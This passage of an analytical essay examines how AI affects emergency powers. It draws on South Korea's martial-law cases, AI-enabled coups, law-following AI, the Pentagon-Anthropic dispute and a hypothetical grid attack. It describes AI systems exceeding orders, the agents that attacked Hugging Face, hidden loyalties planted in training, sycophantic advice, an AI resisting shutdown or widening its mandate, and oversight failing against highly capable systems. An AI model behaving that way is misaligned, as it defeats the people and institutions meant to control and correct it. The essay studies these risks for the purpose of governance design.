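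Yoon's main case is on appeal. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. The appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

In November 2026 the Supreme Court called the martial law unconstitutional and illegal in the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo. The trial court had sentenced Han to 23 years, partly because it thought he had a duty to stop the declaration, and the appeal court reduced the sentence to 15. The Supreme Court sent the case back. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the majority found that Han's proposal to call a cabinet meeting did not prove he wanted to help Yoon, and that no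 such meeting could have constrained him.

The South Korean case is good evidence that a written check can work if people give it time, but weaker evidence that they usually will. In January 2025, Yoon's presidential guards obeyed him and spent more than five hours blocking investigators who had come to arrest him, although most of the guards stood aside at the next attempt. In 1933 the German police enforced the Reichstag Fire Decree with few signs of reluctance. Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but Yoon could not remove it by giving an order.

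### Obedience without officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, coups have needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but AI systems could replace these people. A head of state could insist that the systems obey him personally. Someone who helps train them could give them a hidden loyalty that tests fail to detect. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than their opponents.

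An emergency gives a head of state a good excuse to demand personal obedience, since he can present it as a way to act faster. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to whoever directs them and treat the law only as something that could get that person into trouble. Gross's model relies on the fear of prison or a lawsuit to make an official hesitate before breaking the law, and such a system does not have that fear.

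Clearing a parliament still takes soldiers, so in the near future AI will replace clerks and analysts sooner than it replaces men like Kwak. Officials carry out many emergency measures, such as freezing bank accounts or cancelling travel permits, mainly by computer. The courts found that Han had discussed cutting off electricity and water to media outlets critical of Yoon. That would have required cooperation from the people who run the supply, but software that controls a power network could cut off the electricity in seconds.

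AI could also make the remaining officials more obedient. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that American presidents have never really controlled the executive branch, because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. Employees can misread an instruction, work slowly, or never learn what the president wants. An AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against his likely preferences and generate his "opinion" on matters he has never considered. Rozenshtein points out that in 2025 the Trump administration used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a choice between new conditions and resignation. The same technology could search their other messages for signs of dissent.

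In Seoul, a system of this kind might have identified the airspace officer as an obstacle within minutes, and a superior could have overruled him. Rozenshtein concludes that the slowness and independence of a bureaucracy may help prevent tyranny. This is persuasive when a president wants to break the law, but the same slowness also delays lawful orders, such as an order to rescue people from a flood.

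AI systems do not reliably obey anyone. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and similar agents could also exceed a president's orders. But this is little comfort to citizens, since Kwak disobeyed because of what he had been told to do, whereas an AI system may ignore a lawful limit as easily as an unlawful command.

### Three minutes before dawn

Rozenshtein also describes a hypothetical cyber exchange. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military's AI system probes the controls of the electricity grid on the American east coast. An American military system detects the intrusion within 30 milliseconds and calculates a 99.7 per cent probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack. In less than a second it rates monitoring and blocking as inadequate and selects a counterattack, using authority officials delegated to it beforehand. Within three minutes of the probe,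 it has disabled the foreign country's air defences and disrupted its military communications. An officer learns of this at 3:51 a.m. and the president at 7:30, while leaders in Congress find out from the news.

None of the usual limits on emergency power would matter here. The South Korean Assembly voted a little over two and a half hours after Yoon's declaration, which is very fast for a legislature but would still have been far too late in this case. Under Ackerman's proposal, the legislature first votes after a week or two. By then the foreign government might have retaliated, and Congress would be voting on a war already under way.

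However, the danger in Rozenshtein's example does not require such speed. The American system has detected preparations for a *future* attack, so there is time to wake an official. Blocking the intruder would be a temporary solution, but it might well last until morning. The officials who wrote the protocol could have let the system block intrusions on its own but required a person's approval to attack another country.

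They would find that harder to arrange if the foreign system were already shutting down hospitals. Even then, somebody has to decide in advance which responses the machine may select. A legislature or court can still act at that stage, and it needs to see the protocol before anyone uses it. Rozenshtein expects secrecy to prevent this, because the government can classify the rules and few outsiders could understand the system anyway.

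### Leaders who see what the system shows them

A leader may keep the right to decide but lose much of her control over the decision. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on the history of imperial China, where emperors had the final word but depended on others for information. In a famous story from the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had called it a deer. After that, people at court had little reason to correct Zhao Gao. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first.

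Niu thinks AI systems can acquire similar influence when they select the evidence, summarise it and draft the recommendation. Approving a polished draft is much easier than reconstructing the files behind it. Developers also train many systems on human approval, which can teach them to agree with the user. In the port city from the opening section, a minister might ask an AI system every week whether the quarantine was still necessary. She would still sign each extension herself, but if she had publicly defended the quarantine, the system might give her the answer she seemed to want.

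Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. This fits the theory that such governments deal with failures quietly, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they have fewer failures. Niu claims only to have tested whether the theory is plausible.

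Human advisers filter information too. In the Japanese American case, government lawyers withheld intelligence reports, but other officials had written those reports, and researchers eventually found them. If every department uses the same AI system to assess a threat, they may all agree because they have all relied on the same mistake by that system.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines an extreme case, in which an AI system far more capable than any human institution holds a limited role in government. Legislators can tolerate a secretive central bank because they can still question its governor, judge its results and replace its leaders. Each of these checks can make up for weakness in another. Rost argues that all of these checks weaken together if the gap in ability is large enough, because each requires overseers who can evaluate the system's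 work.

Rost uses Cincinnatus as an example of someone who accepts limits on his own power. He argues that the Roman arrangement worked because a dictator was not vastly more able than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to resign, and would have suffered if he had refused. Rost repeats the claim of a strict six-month limit, which Wilson doubts, but Rost's explanation depends more on Roman society than on that rule. An AI system has no neighbours or later career, so it lacks these social reasons to give up power.

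Rost expects a crisis to widen such a system's powers. To stop a pandemic or a financial collapse, it might exceed its mandate, and people would then be inclined to approve its actions because they had worked. This resembles ratification in Gross's model, except that the public may be unable to tell whether a milder measure would have worked as well. No system of this kind exists yet, and Rost allows that several systems checking one another might do better than one. People can also judge some results, such as whether infections fell, without understanding the system's reasoning.

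The people subject to the orders face a different problem, because an official or company may act on a correlation found by a computer as though a law required it, although no legislature has passed one. Dan McQuillan's *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015) applies Agamben's phrase "force of law" to these predictions made from data. In an epidemic, for example, officials could confine a family to their flat because of a risk score, even though no doctor had found them infectious. Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that autonomous AI is becoming a power that law cannot classify as legal or illegal and so cannot hold to account.

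McQuillan identifies a real danger, but neither argument shows that legal controls cannot work. A court can ask which statute allowed the health ministry to confine the family, and release them if there is none. In June 2026 a single official's letter took two of the most capable AI models offline, which is hard to reconcile with Veitch's view that states are losing control. Deciding who is responsible is more difficult. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) suggests that a system is just a tool as long as its users effectively control it, but may itself hold power if it learns its own behaviour and acts too fast for them to direct. A legislature should not let a minister avoid responsibility on this ground, since she chose to rely on the system.

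### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI systems in government should refuse to break the law, even when their superiors order them to. They mean core parts of constitutional and criminal law, not every minor rule. The government could not use a system in certain roles unless it had been shown to follow the law. Lawmakers could also let courts cancel directives from unsuitable systems, or require the government to run AI only on chips that reject uncertified systems.

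The proposal tries to make software refuse orders as Kwak did. Its main advantage is that a refusal can prevent harm, whereas lawsuits come after it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the scholars at a meeting in Cambridge disputed that liability would deter government AI systems less than it deters human officials.

An AI system that follows the law must work out what the law is. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind a president never come before a court. The prediction must also leave out some factors that would affect the result, such as the chance of hiding evidence or getting a pardon.

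Another difficulty, which *Law-Following AI* leaves open, is the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that waterboarding was lawful. An AI system that accepted their opinion would have helped the interrogators, while one that rejected it would have put its own judgment above that of the officials the president appointed to decide such questions. Refusal seems better in that case, but Congress would have to authorise it beforehand, and a president might argue that Congress had no right to do so.

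### When the emergency has changed the law

The proposal becomes much harder to apply when a valid emergency suspends some of the law the system is supposed to follow. The system would then have to determine whether the declaration was valid, which rules it suspended and whether it was still in force.

Some of these questions were easy when President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024. Under martial law, Article 77 of the constitution lets the government restrict the press and public assembly and alter the powers of the executive and the courts, but not those of the legislature. An AI system that followed the law could therefore have refused to help close the Assembly without deciding whether Yoon's declaration was valid. An order to censor a newspaper would have been harder, because the constitution allows censorship under a valid declaration, and the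 Constitutional Court didn't rule this one invalid until four months later.

The Reichstag Fire Decree is a more troubling example, because the constitution let President Hindenburg suspend every right the decree listed. An AI system that followed German law in March 1933 would probably have helped the police open letters and detain communists, though it might have refused to torture them. Law-following AI protects rights only as far as the emergency law does, so it cannot replace a constitution that puts some rights beyond suspension.

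Someone also has to tell the system that the law has changed. If the president does this, he can suspend a right simply by announcing it, and the system offers no protection from the person most likely to abuse that power. The system could instead keep applying ordinary law until parliament confirmed the suspension, and go back to that law automatically on a fixed date. This would delay the emergency response in the first hours, when parliament may be unable to meet. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by listing a few reversible measures, such as closing a road, that the system may carry out before the vote.

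Whoever maintains the channel for these legal updates would have great power, because a forged or mistaken notice could change the behaviour of every system at once. *Law-Following AI* raises the same worry about judges. If one district judge could reinterpret the law for all law-following systems, that judge would face enormous pressure, and even an honest error would spread to all of them. The article suggests that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

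Uniformity among AI systems is a drawback even when nobody interferes with them. The soldiers and police in Seoul reached different conclusions, so the result did not depend on one person's reading of the constitution. Copies of a single AI system would probably all refuse or all comply. If they wrongly refused to open a floodgate, no braver or more sensible colleague could open it instead.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

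A dispute in early 2026 tested who may set limits on a government's AI systems. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models for classified work and wanted to be able to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to back down. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

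Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute.

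The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use lawful powers. This argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and another company might choose much worse limits. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Anthropic also argued that its models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control.

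The two positions differ most in an emergency. Permission to use a system for "all lawful purposes" expands whenever a declaration or a new legal opinion makes more things lawful. Anthropic's exceptions would have stayed the same, which would protect citizens from a bad emergency law but might also deny the government something it needed. OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that one company's refusal has limited effect when the government can go to another. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was more worrying, because a government could try to use an emergency power to remove a limit on its use of such powers.

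Congress would be a better place to settle the matter. It has more authority than a company to forbid a particular military use, and it has less to gain from an exception than the department that wants to use the system. A statutory ban would also apply to every supplier. Congress had not enacted either of the limits that the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over.

### AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

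AI could also strengthen the institutions that restrain an emergency government. Judges took three months to rule on the takeover of Prussia and three years to rule against the detentions at Belmarsh. If a government detained 5,000 people after an attack, an AI system could search their files within a day and list the people against whom officials had recorded no evidence, so that judges could hear their cases first. A parliamentary committee could search a ministry's records before each vote on an extension, which would make Ackerman's plan to give the opposition the files much more practical.

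Automation can also leave better records. Yoon could destroy a paper proclamation, but he would have found it much harder to hide his orders if an AI system had carried them out and an independent auditor held a copy of its log. *Law-Following AI* adds that people may be unable to supervise very capable systems without help, so governments may need trusted AI systems to monitor the others. On this view, keeping AI out of government could weaken oversight.

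Rozenshtein favours measures such as an inspector general for AI with access to classified systems, more technical staff for Congress and independent experts for the courts. But he acknowledges that the agencies might win over the inspector, a president might veto the necessary legislation, and members of Congress might be unwilling to challenge the president even if they understood a system perfectly.

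The executive would also have a large advantage because it holds the data. An opposition committee's AI system cannot find a detainee whose file the ministry has not handed over. Better software will not help courts and legislatures much until they have a legal right to the records and some way to test whether the records are complete. They should also use a different AI model from the ministry's, since the same model might miss in the files what it missed when making the decisions.

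## The models applied to one AI emergency

A hypothetical country has a president, a two-chamber legislature and independent courts. One Monday, AI agents break into the control systems of its power grid and cut off electricity to ten million people. Nobody knows who launched them. The president takes control of a leading AI system from the company that built it, along with the data centres it runs on. Her officials use the system to find the agents, reroute electricity and block accounts that seem connected to the attack.

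In his proposals for the Cato Institute, Frazier gives AI-based disruption of the power grid as an example of what might justify emergency powers. He also reports that in October an AI company's employee speculated that swarms of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take hospital systems offline. Rozenshtein imagines an attack on American infrastructure after which the president has AI systems monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The immediate crisis passes in 48 hours, just as the hypothetical country has its electricity back by Wednesday, but Rozenshtein's government never dismantles the surveillance.

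### The first hour

Under both the Roman rules and Rossiter's, somebody other than the president must declare the emergency. An hour is enough for this only if the country has already chosen that person and a deputy in another city. The data centres' operators can make the rule easier to enforce by requiring two digital keys before they hand over the system, of which the president would hold only one. She could still send police to force the operators to proceed without the second key, but many people would know. Rossiter also wants the order to include provisions for ending it, and an hour is long enough to add an end date.

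Ackerman would let the president act alone at this stage, but a blackout might not count as the deadly attack he requires. He also distinguishes relief, which deals with the present disaster, from prevention, which deals with the next one. Relief powers, such as seizing property, worry him less because the government is unlikely to treat the owners as political enemies. Using the AI system to restore electricity is relief, while using it to search private messages for accomplices is prevention. The same system can do both within a minute, and outsiders can tell which it did only from its logs. The country therefore needs a rule requiring that a copy of the logs go to someone outside the executive from the start.

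If no statute covers the seizure, Gross would have the president break the law and admit it later. Judges and voters can do almost nothing to stop her in the first hour. The main restraint on her is probably the company's engineers, whose help she needs to run the system.

### Two weeks

The president now says that copies of the agents may have survived, and she keeps the system. A Roman dictator appointed to restore electricity would have resigned on Wednesday, but one appointed to end the danger from AI agents might never finish. The wording of the task therefore matters more at this stage than the six-month limit. Rossiter's rule that emergency powers must not outlast the crisis raises the same dispute over whether the crisis has ended, but he would at least not let the president settle it.

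Under Ackerman's scheme, the legislature must have approved the emergency by now. If the blackout kept members from meeting, a smaller body could stand in for them, like the joint committee in Germany's constitution. If the legislature votes no, the president's legal authority ends, but her officials can still log in to the system. For the vote to have a practical effect, their access must expire automatically unless somebody outside the executive renews it.

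In this case, the technical body that Frazier proposes must be independent of the president as well as the company, because she controls the system that may be best at tracing the agents. Experts who have to use that system cannot check her claim independently.

Gross's model now requires officials to disclose what they did on Monday, because publishing it would no longer help the attackers much. Nobody can force the president to confess, although the outside logs make concealment harder. The company can ask a court to return its data centres, but judges will probably defer to the government on whether the danger continues. Most voters will probably be grateful that the power is on.

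### Two months

By now the system screens bank payments for signs of surviving agents and has frozen 40,000 accounts. Ackerman's 60 per cent vote is due a little over two months after the attack. His opposition-led committee would need the logs, the instructions that officials gave the system, and permission to test it. He cites Ethiopia's constitution, which requires an inquiry board to publish within a month the names of everyone arrested under an emergency and the reasons. The committee could adapt this by telling each account holder why their account was frozen. Legislators should know before they vote whether a risk score was the only reason in most cases.

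Courts can sometimes decide a case quickly. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills less than eight weeks after he took them, and he gave them back. A court in the hypothetical country could likewise decide who may authorise the seizure of the data centres, even if it did not know how many agents had survived. It would find Rossiter's rule against doing more than the crisis requires much harder to enforce, because the evidence on whether every payment needs screening is inside the seized system.

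The Roman rules add little two months in, since the term has four months left and nobody can make its holder leave early. Gross's model is more useful because legislators could ratify the seizure but not the payment screening, which would leave the officials responsible for the screening open to lawsuits.

Political constraints may be weaker than usual because the president can use the system to defend the emergency. Rozenshtein describes a future scandal in which a parent worried about safety and a neighbour worried about civil liberties each receive a different AI-written story in the president's favour. He argues that the First Amendment would not prevent this, since it does not restrict the government's own speech. Ackerman would forbid censorship during an emergency, but that rule would not stop the president from drowning out opponents. A ban on using the system for public messages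 would cover this, and the logs would record any violations.

### Six months

Anyone can check whether a Roman dictator's six-month term has ended, but a modern president stays in office, so the time limit has to apply to her officials' access to the AI system. Under Ackerman's scheme, the first vote requiring an 80 per cent majority comes between six and a quarter and seven and a quarter months after the attack, if the legislature was in session that day.

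Courts may also be more willing to question the length of an emergency by this stage. Almost seven months after Michigan's governor first declared a Covid-19 emergency, the state's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely. But the public judgment Gross calls for should wait until the president no longer controls the system, because she could use it to investigate the legislators and prosecutors judging her. Rossiter would require the president to give up the system first.

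An election may be due by this point. Ackerman suggests that a constitution might allow one postponement of up to six months, but only if 80 per cent of the legislature approves. A president with a bare majority could not then postpone the election.

### One year

Under Ackerman's scheme, keeping the emergency in force for a year would take three 80 per cent votes. The legislature could avoid those votes by passing an ordinary statute. Rost warns that if an AI system performs well, lawmakers may keep giving it new work, each time by a proper democratic decision. The grid has not failed since January, so they might add the water supply and then the railways. With no emergency in force, the Roman time limit and Ackerman's escalator would no longer apply, and a court would probably uphold the statute.

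Keeping the emergency system is not necessarily a failure, since voters may reasonably want to keep it if it runs the grid better than people did. Rossiter's ban on permanent emergency measures could still usefully delay that decision. The system would have to stop first, and the legislature could bring it back only after an open debate and an election. A later majority could repeal that rule, but would have to do so publicly. Gross would also want a separate decision on keeping the system, because approving what the president did in January does not mean approving the system permanently.

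### Fixed terms and improving systems

Unlike a Roman dictator, an AI system might become more capable during its term. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by the length of task, in human expert time, that a system should complete with a given reliability, such as 50 per cent. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the plot showed this length doubling every four months before METR updated the plot on 20 November. An earlier METR estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months.

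If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months.

| Time since the attack | Growth if *d* is 4 months | Growth if *d* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| Two months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Ackerman's first 80 per cent vote | 3.0 to 3.5 times | 1.9 to 2.1 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |

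The doubling time is more reliable than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. A 10 per cent change either way would put growth over the six months between about 2.6 and 3.2 times. But an error in the human completion times could make the lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3. As of January, METR (2026) had measured those times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

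The same multiple also doesn't always represent the same progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) recalculated the figures for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Progress on real work is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. In a breakdown by type of work, the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them. The commentator Naam argues from similar company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than METR's trend implies and are lengthening more slowly. Judgment is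 a particular weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

The pace of AI development could also increase. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

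Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure political power. METR's definition rests on software tasks, whereas the president's power depends on which networks the system can enter, whose data it holds and who must obey its decisions. She could quickly and greatly increase that power by connecting the system to the tax records, without any improvement in the software. A highly capable system that could only write reports would give her much less power. A system that fails at half its tasks may be dangerous if it controls a power grid, even if that success rate is impressive in a laboratory.

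Still, the comparison shows that a legislature should define precisely what it approves. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. At that rate, officials could replace the seized system with a more capable one between two of Ackerman's votes. The authorisation should therefore name the version of the system and the networks it may enter, and changing either should require a new vote.

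### Giving power back when the systems remain

Truman could give up a seized steel mill by returning it to its owners. The president in this case can return the data centres as easily, but she may keep a copy of the AI system, and nobody can prove that no copies remain. Her officials also hold a year of payment records. They may have trained new systems on those records, and deleting the records will not undo that training. The software links to every bank would also remain.

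Rost cites Ferejohn and Pasquino's criticism that emergency regimes on the Roman pattern are better at granting power than at getting it back. AI widens that gap, because copying a system takes much less effort than finding all the copies. A country can reduce the problem by preparing on the first day. An outside auditor would keep an inventory of every copy, dataset, newly trained system and network connection, and officials could not create another without adding it to the list. When the emergency ended, they would have to account for each item.

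Not everything should be deleted, because Ackerman's final inquiry, Gross's public judgment and any lawsuit would all need the logs. A court could hold the records that might be evidence, and the rest could be deleted. The law could also make it a crime to run a leftover copy of the AI system, and bar officials from relying on its results. A determined president could still hide a copy, but large AI systems need specialised chips, which auditors can inspect more easily than files.

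A hidden copy also loses some of its advantage as newer systems overtake it. The personal records and the links to the banks stay useful longer, so auditors should look for those first.

### An AI system in the emergency office

Suppose the legislature had instead made the AI system the emergency officer, with authority to direct the grid for six months, because no human could react quickly enough.

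Some of the Roman rules would suit the AI system well. It would not have appointed itself, and engineers could limit it to grid controls more tightly than a statute could limit a dictator. That limit might still fail, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated.

An AI system lacks a human dictator's reasons to leave office, because it has no former life to return to and nobody can punish it for staying. It may also have no personal ambition to stay, although a system built to protect the grid whatever the consequences might resist a shutdown that left the grid exposed. The president who benefits from its decisions and the company that supplies it have the clearest reasons to keep it in office.

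Rost considers why a system far more capable than any human institution might accept correction. It might value human control, but researchers do not yet know how to ensure that. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this at that level of ability. It might be too weak to resist, but that contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. He leaves open whether it might decide that keeping people's trust helps it govern. The system in this hypothetical is much less capable than the one he has in mind, so its weakness gives the country some protection, though less with each new version.

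The safest arrangement would end the system's authority and disconnect it from the grid unless the legislature voted to renew it. But if the human operators have left or forgotten how to do the work, disconnecting the system could cause another blackout, and legislators would be afraid to vote against renewal. The country would have to keep a full crew and regularly practise handing control back to them. It would also need a different system, or preferably people, to judge whether the danger continued. Otherwise the system would be advising on how long its own emergency powers should last, which breaks one of Rossiter's rules.

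Gross's model works only if a human takes the blame. The legislature could name an official who had to answer for whatever the system did, and give her the power to disconnect it at any time. Without that power, she could go to prison for something she had no way to prevent.

### The models against the seven questions

The table covers the original case, in which the president controls the system. "Holds" means that a model's answer to the question works as it stands. "Needs" is followed by what must be added to make the answer work. "Fails" means that fixing the model would amount to replacing it with a different one.

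| Question | Roman rules | Rossiter | Ackerman | Gross | Courts | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | Needs a declarer chosen in advance | Needs a declarer chosen in advance | Needs AI attacks as a trigger | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Who receives the powers | Needs a list of everyone with access | Needs a list of everyone with access | Needs a list of everyone with access | Fails | Holds | Fails |
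| What is suspended | Needs a narrow written task | Needs logs held outside the executive | Needs a list of permitted AI uses | Holds | Needs logs held outside the executive | Needs public disclosure |
| For how long | Needs access that expires | Needs access that expires | Needs access that expires | Fails | Needs an end date in the statute | Fails |
| Who can stop it | Fails | Needs an outside key-holder | Needs an outside key-holder | Fails | Needs fast hearings | Needs free elections on time |
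| Who carries out the orders | Needs human operators | Needs human operators | Needs human operators | Needs a named responsible official | Needs operators who obey the courts | Needs human operators |
| What follows | Needs an inventory of copies | Needs an inventory of copies | Needs an inventory of copies | Needs preserved logs | Needs preserved logs | Needs public disclosure |

Gross's model still accounts for the suspension of law, because officials break the law while it stays in force. It fails to stop the emergency because officials are judged afterwards. Courts can still rule on who receives the powers, since judges can decide which office has authority without assessing the danger. Politics fails to limit how long the emergency lasts because the next election may be years away.

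The table omits Schmitt and Agamben because they diagnose emergency power but don't propose a set of limits on it. Schmitt would ask who could switch the system back on after the president lost a vote, whatever the official rules said. It might be the president, or an engineer with the last working key. If the legislature doesn't know who it is, it can't know whether its vote will have any effect.

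Agamben would be more interested in Wednesday, when the electricity came back but the emergency continued. Like Rozenshtein, he would expect the payment screening to become an ordinary part of government. He would also notice the account holders, if no rule specified whether a risk score was enough to freeze their money.
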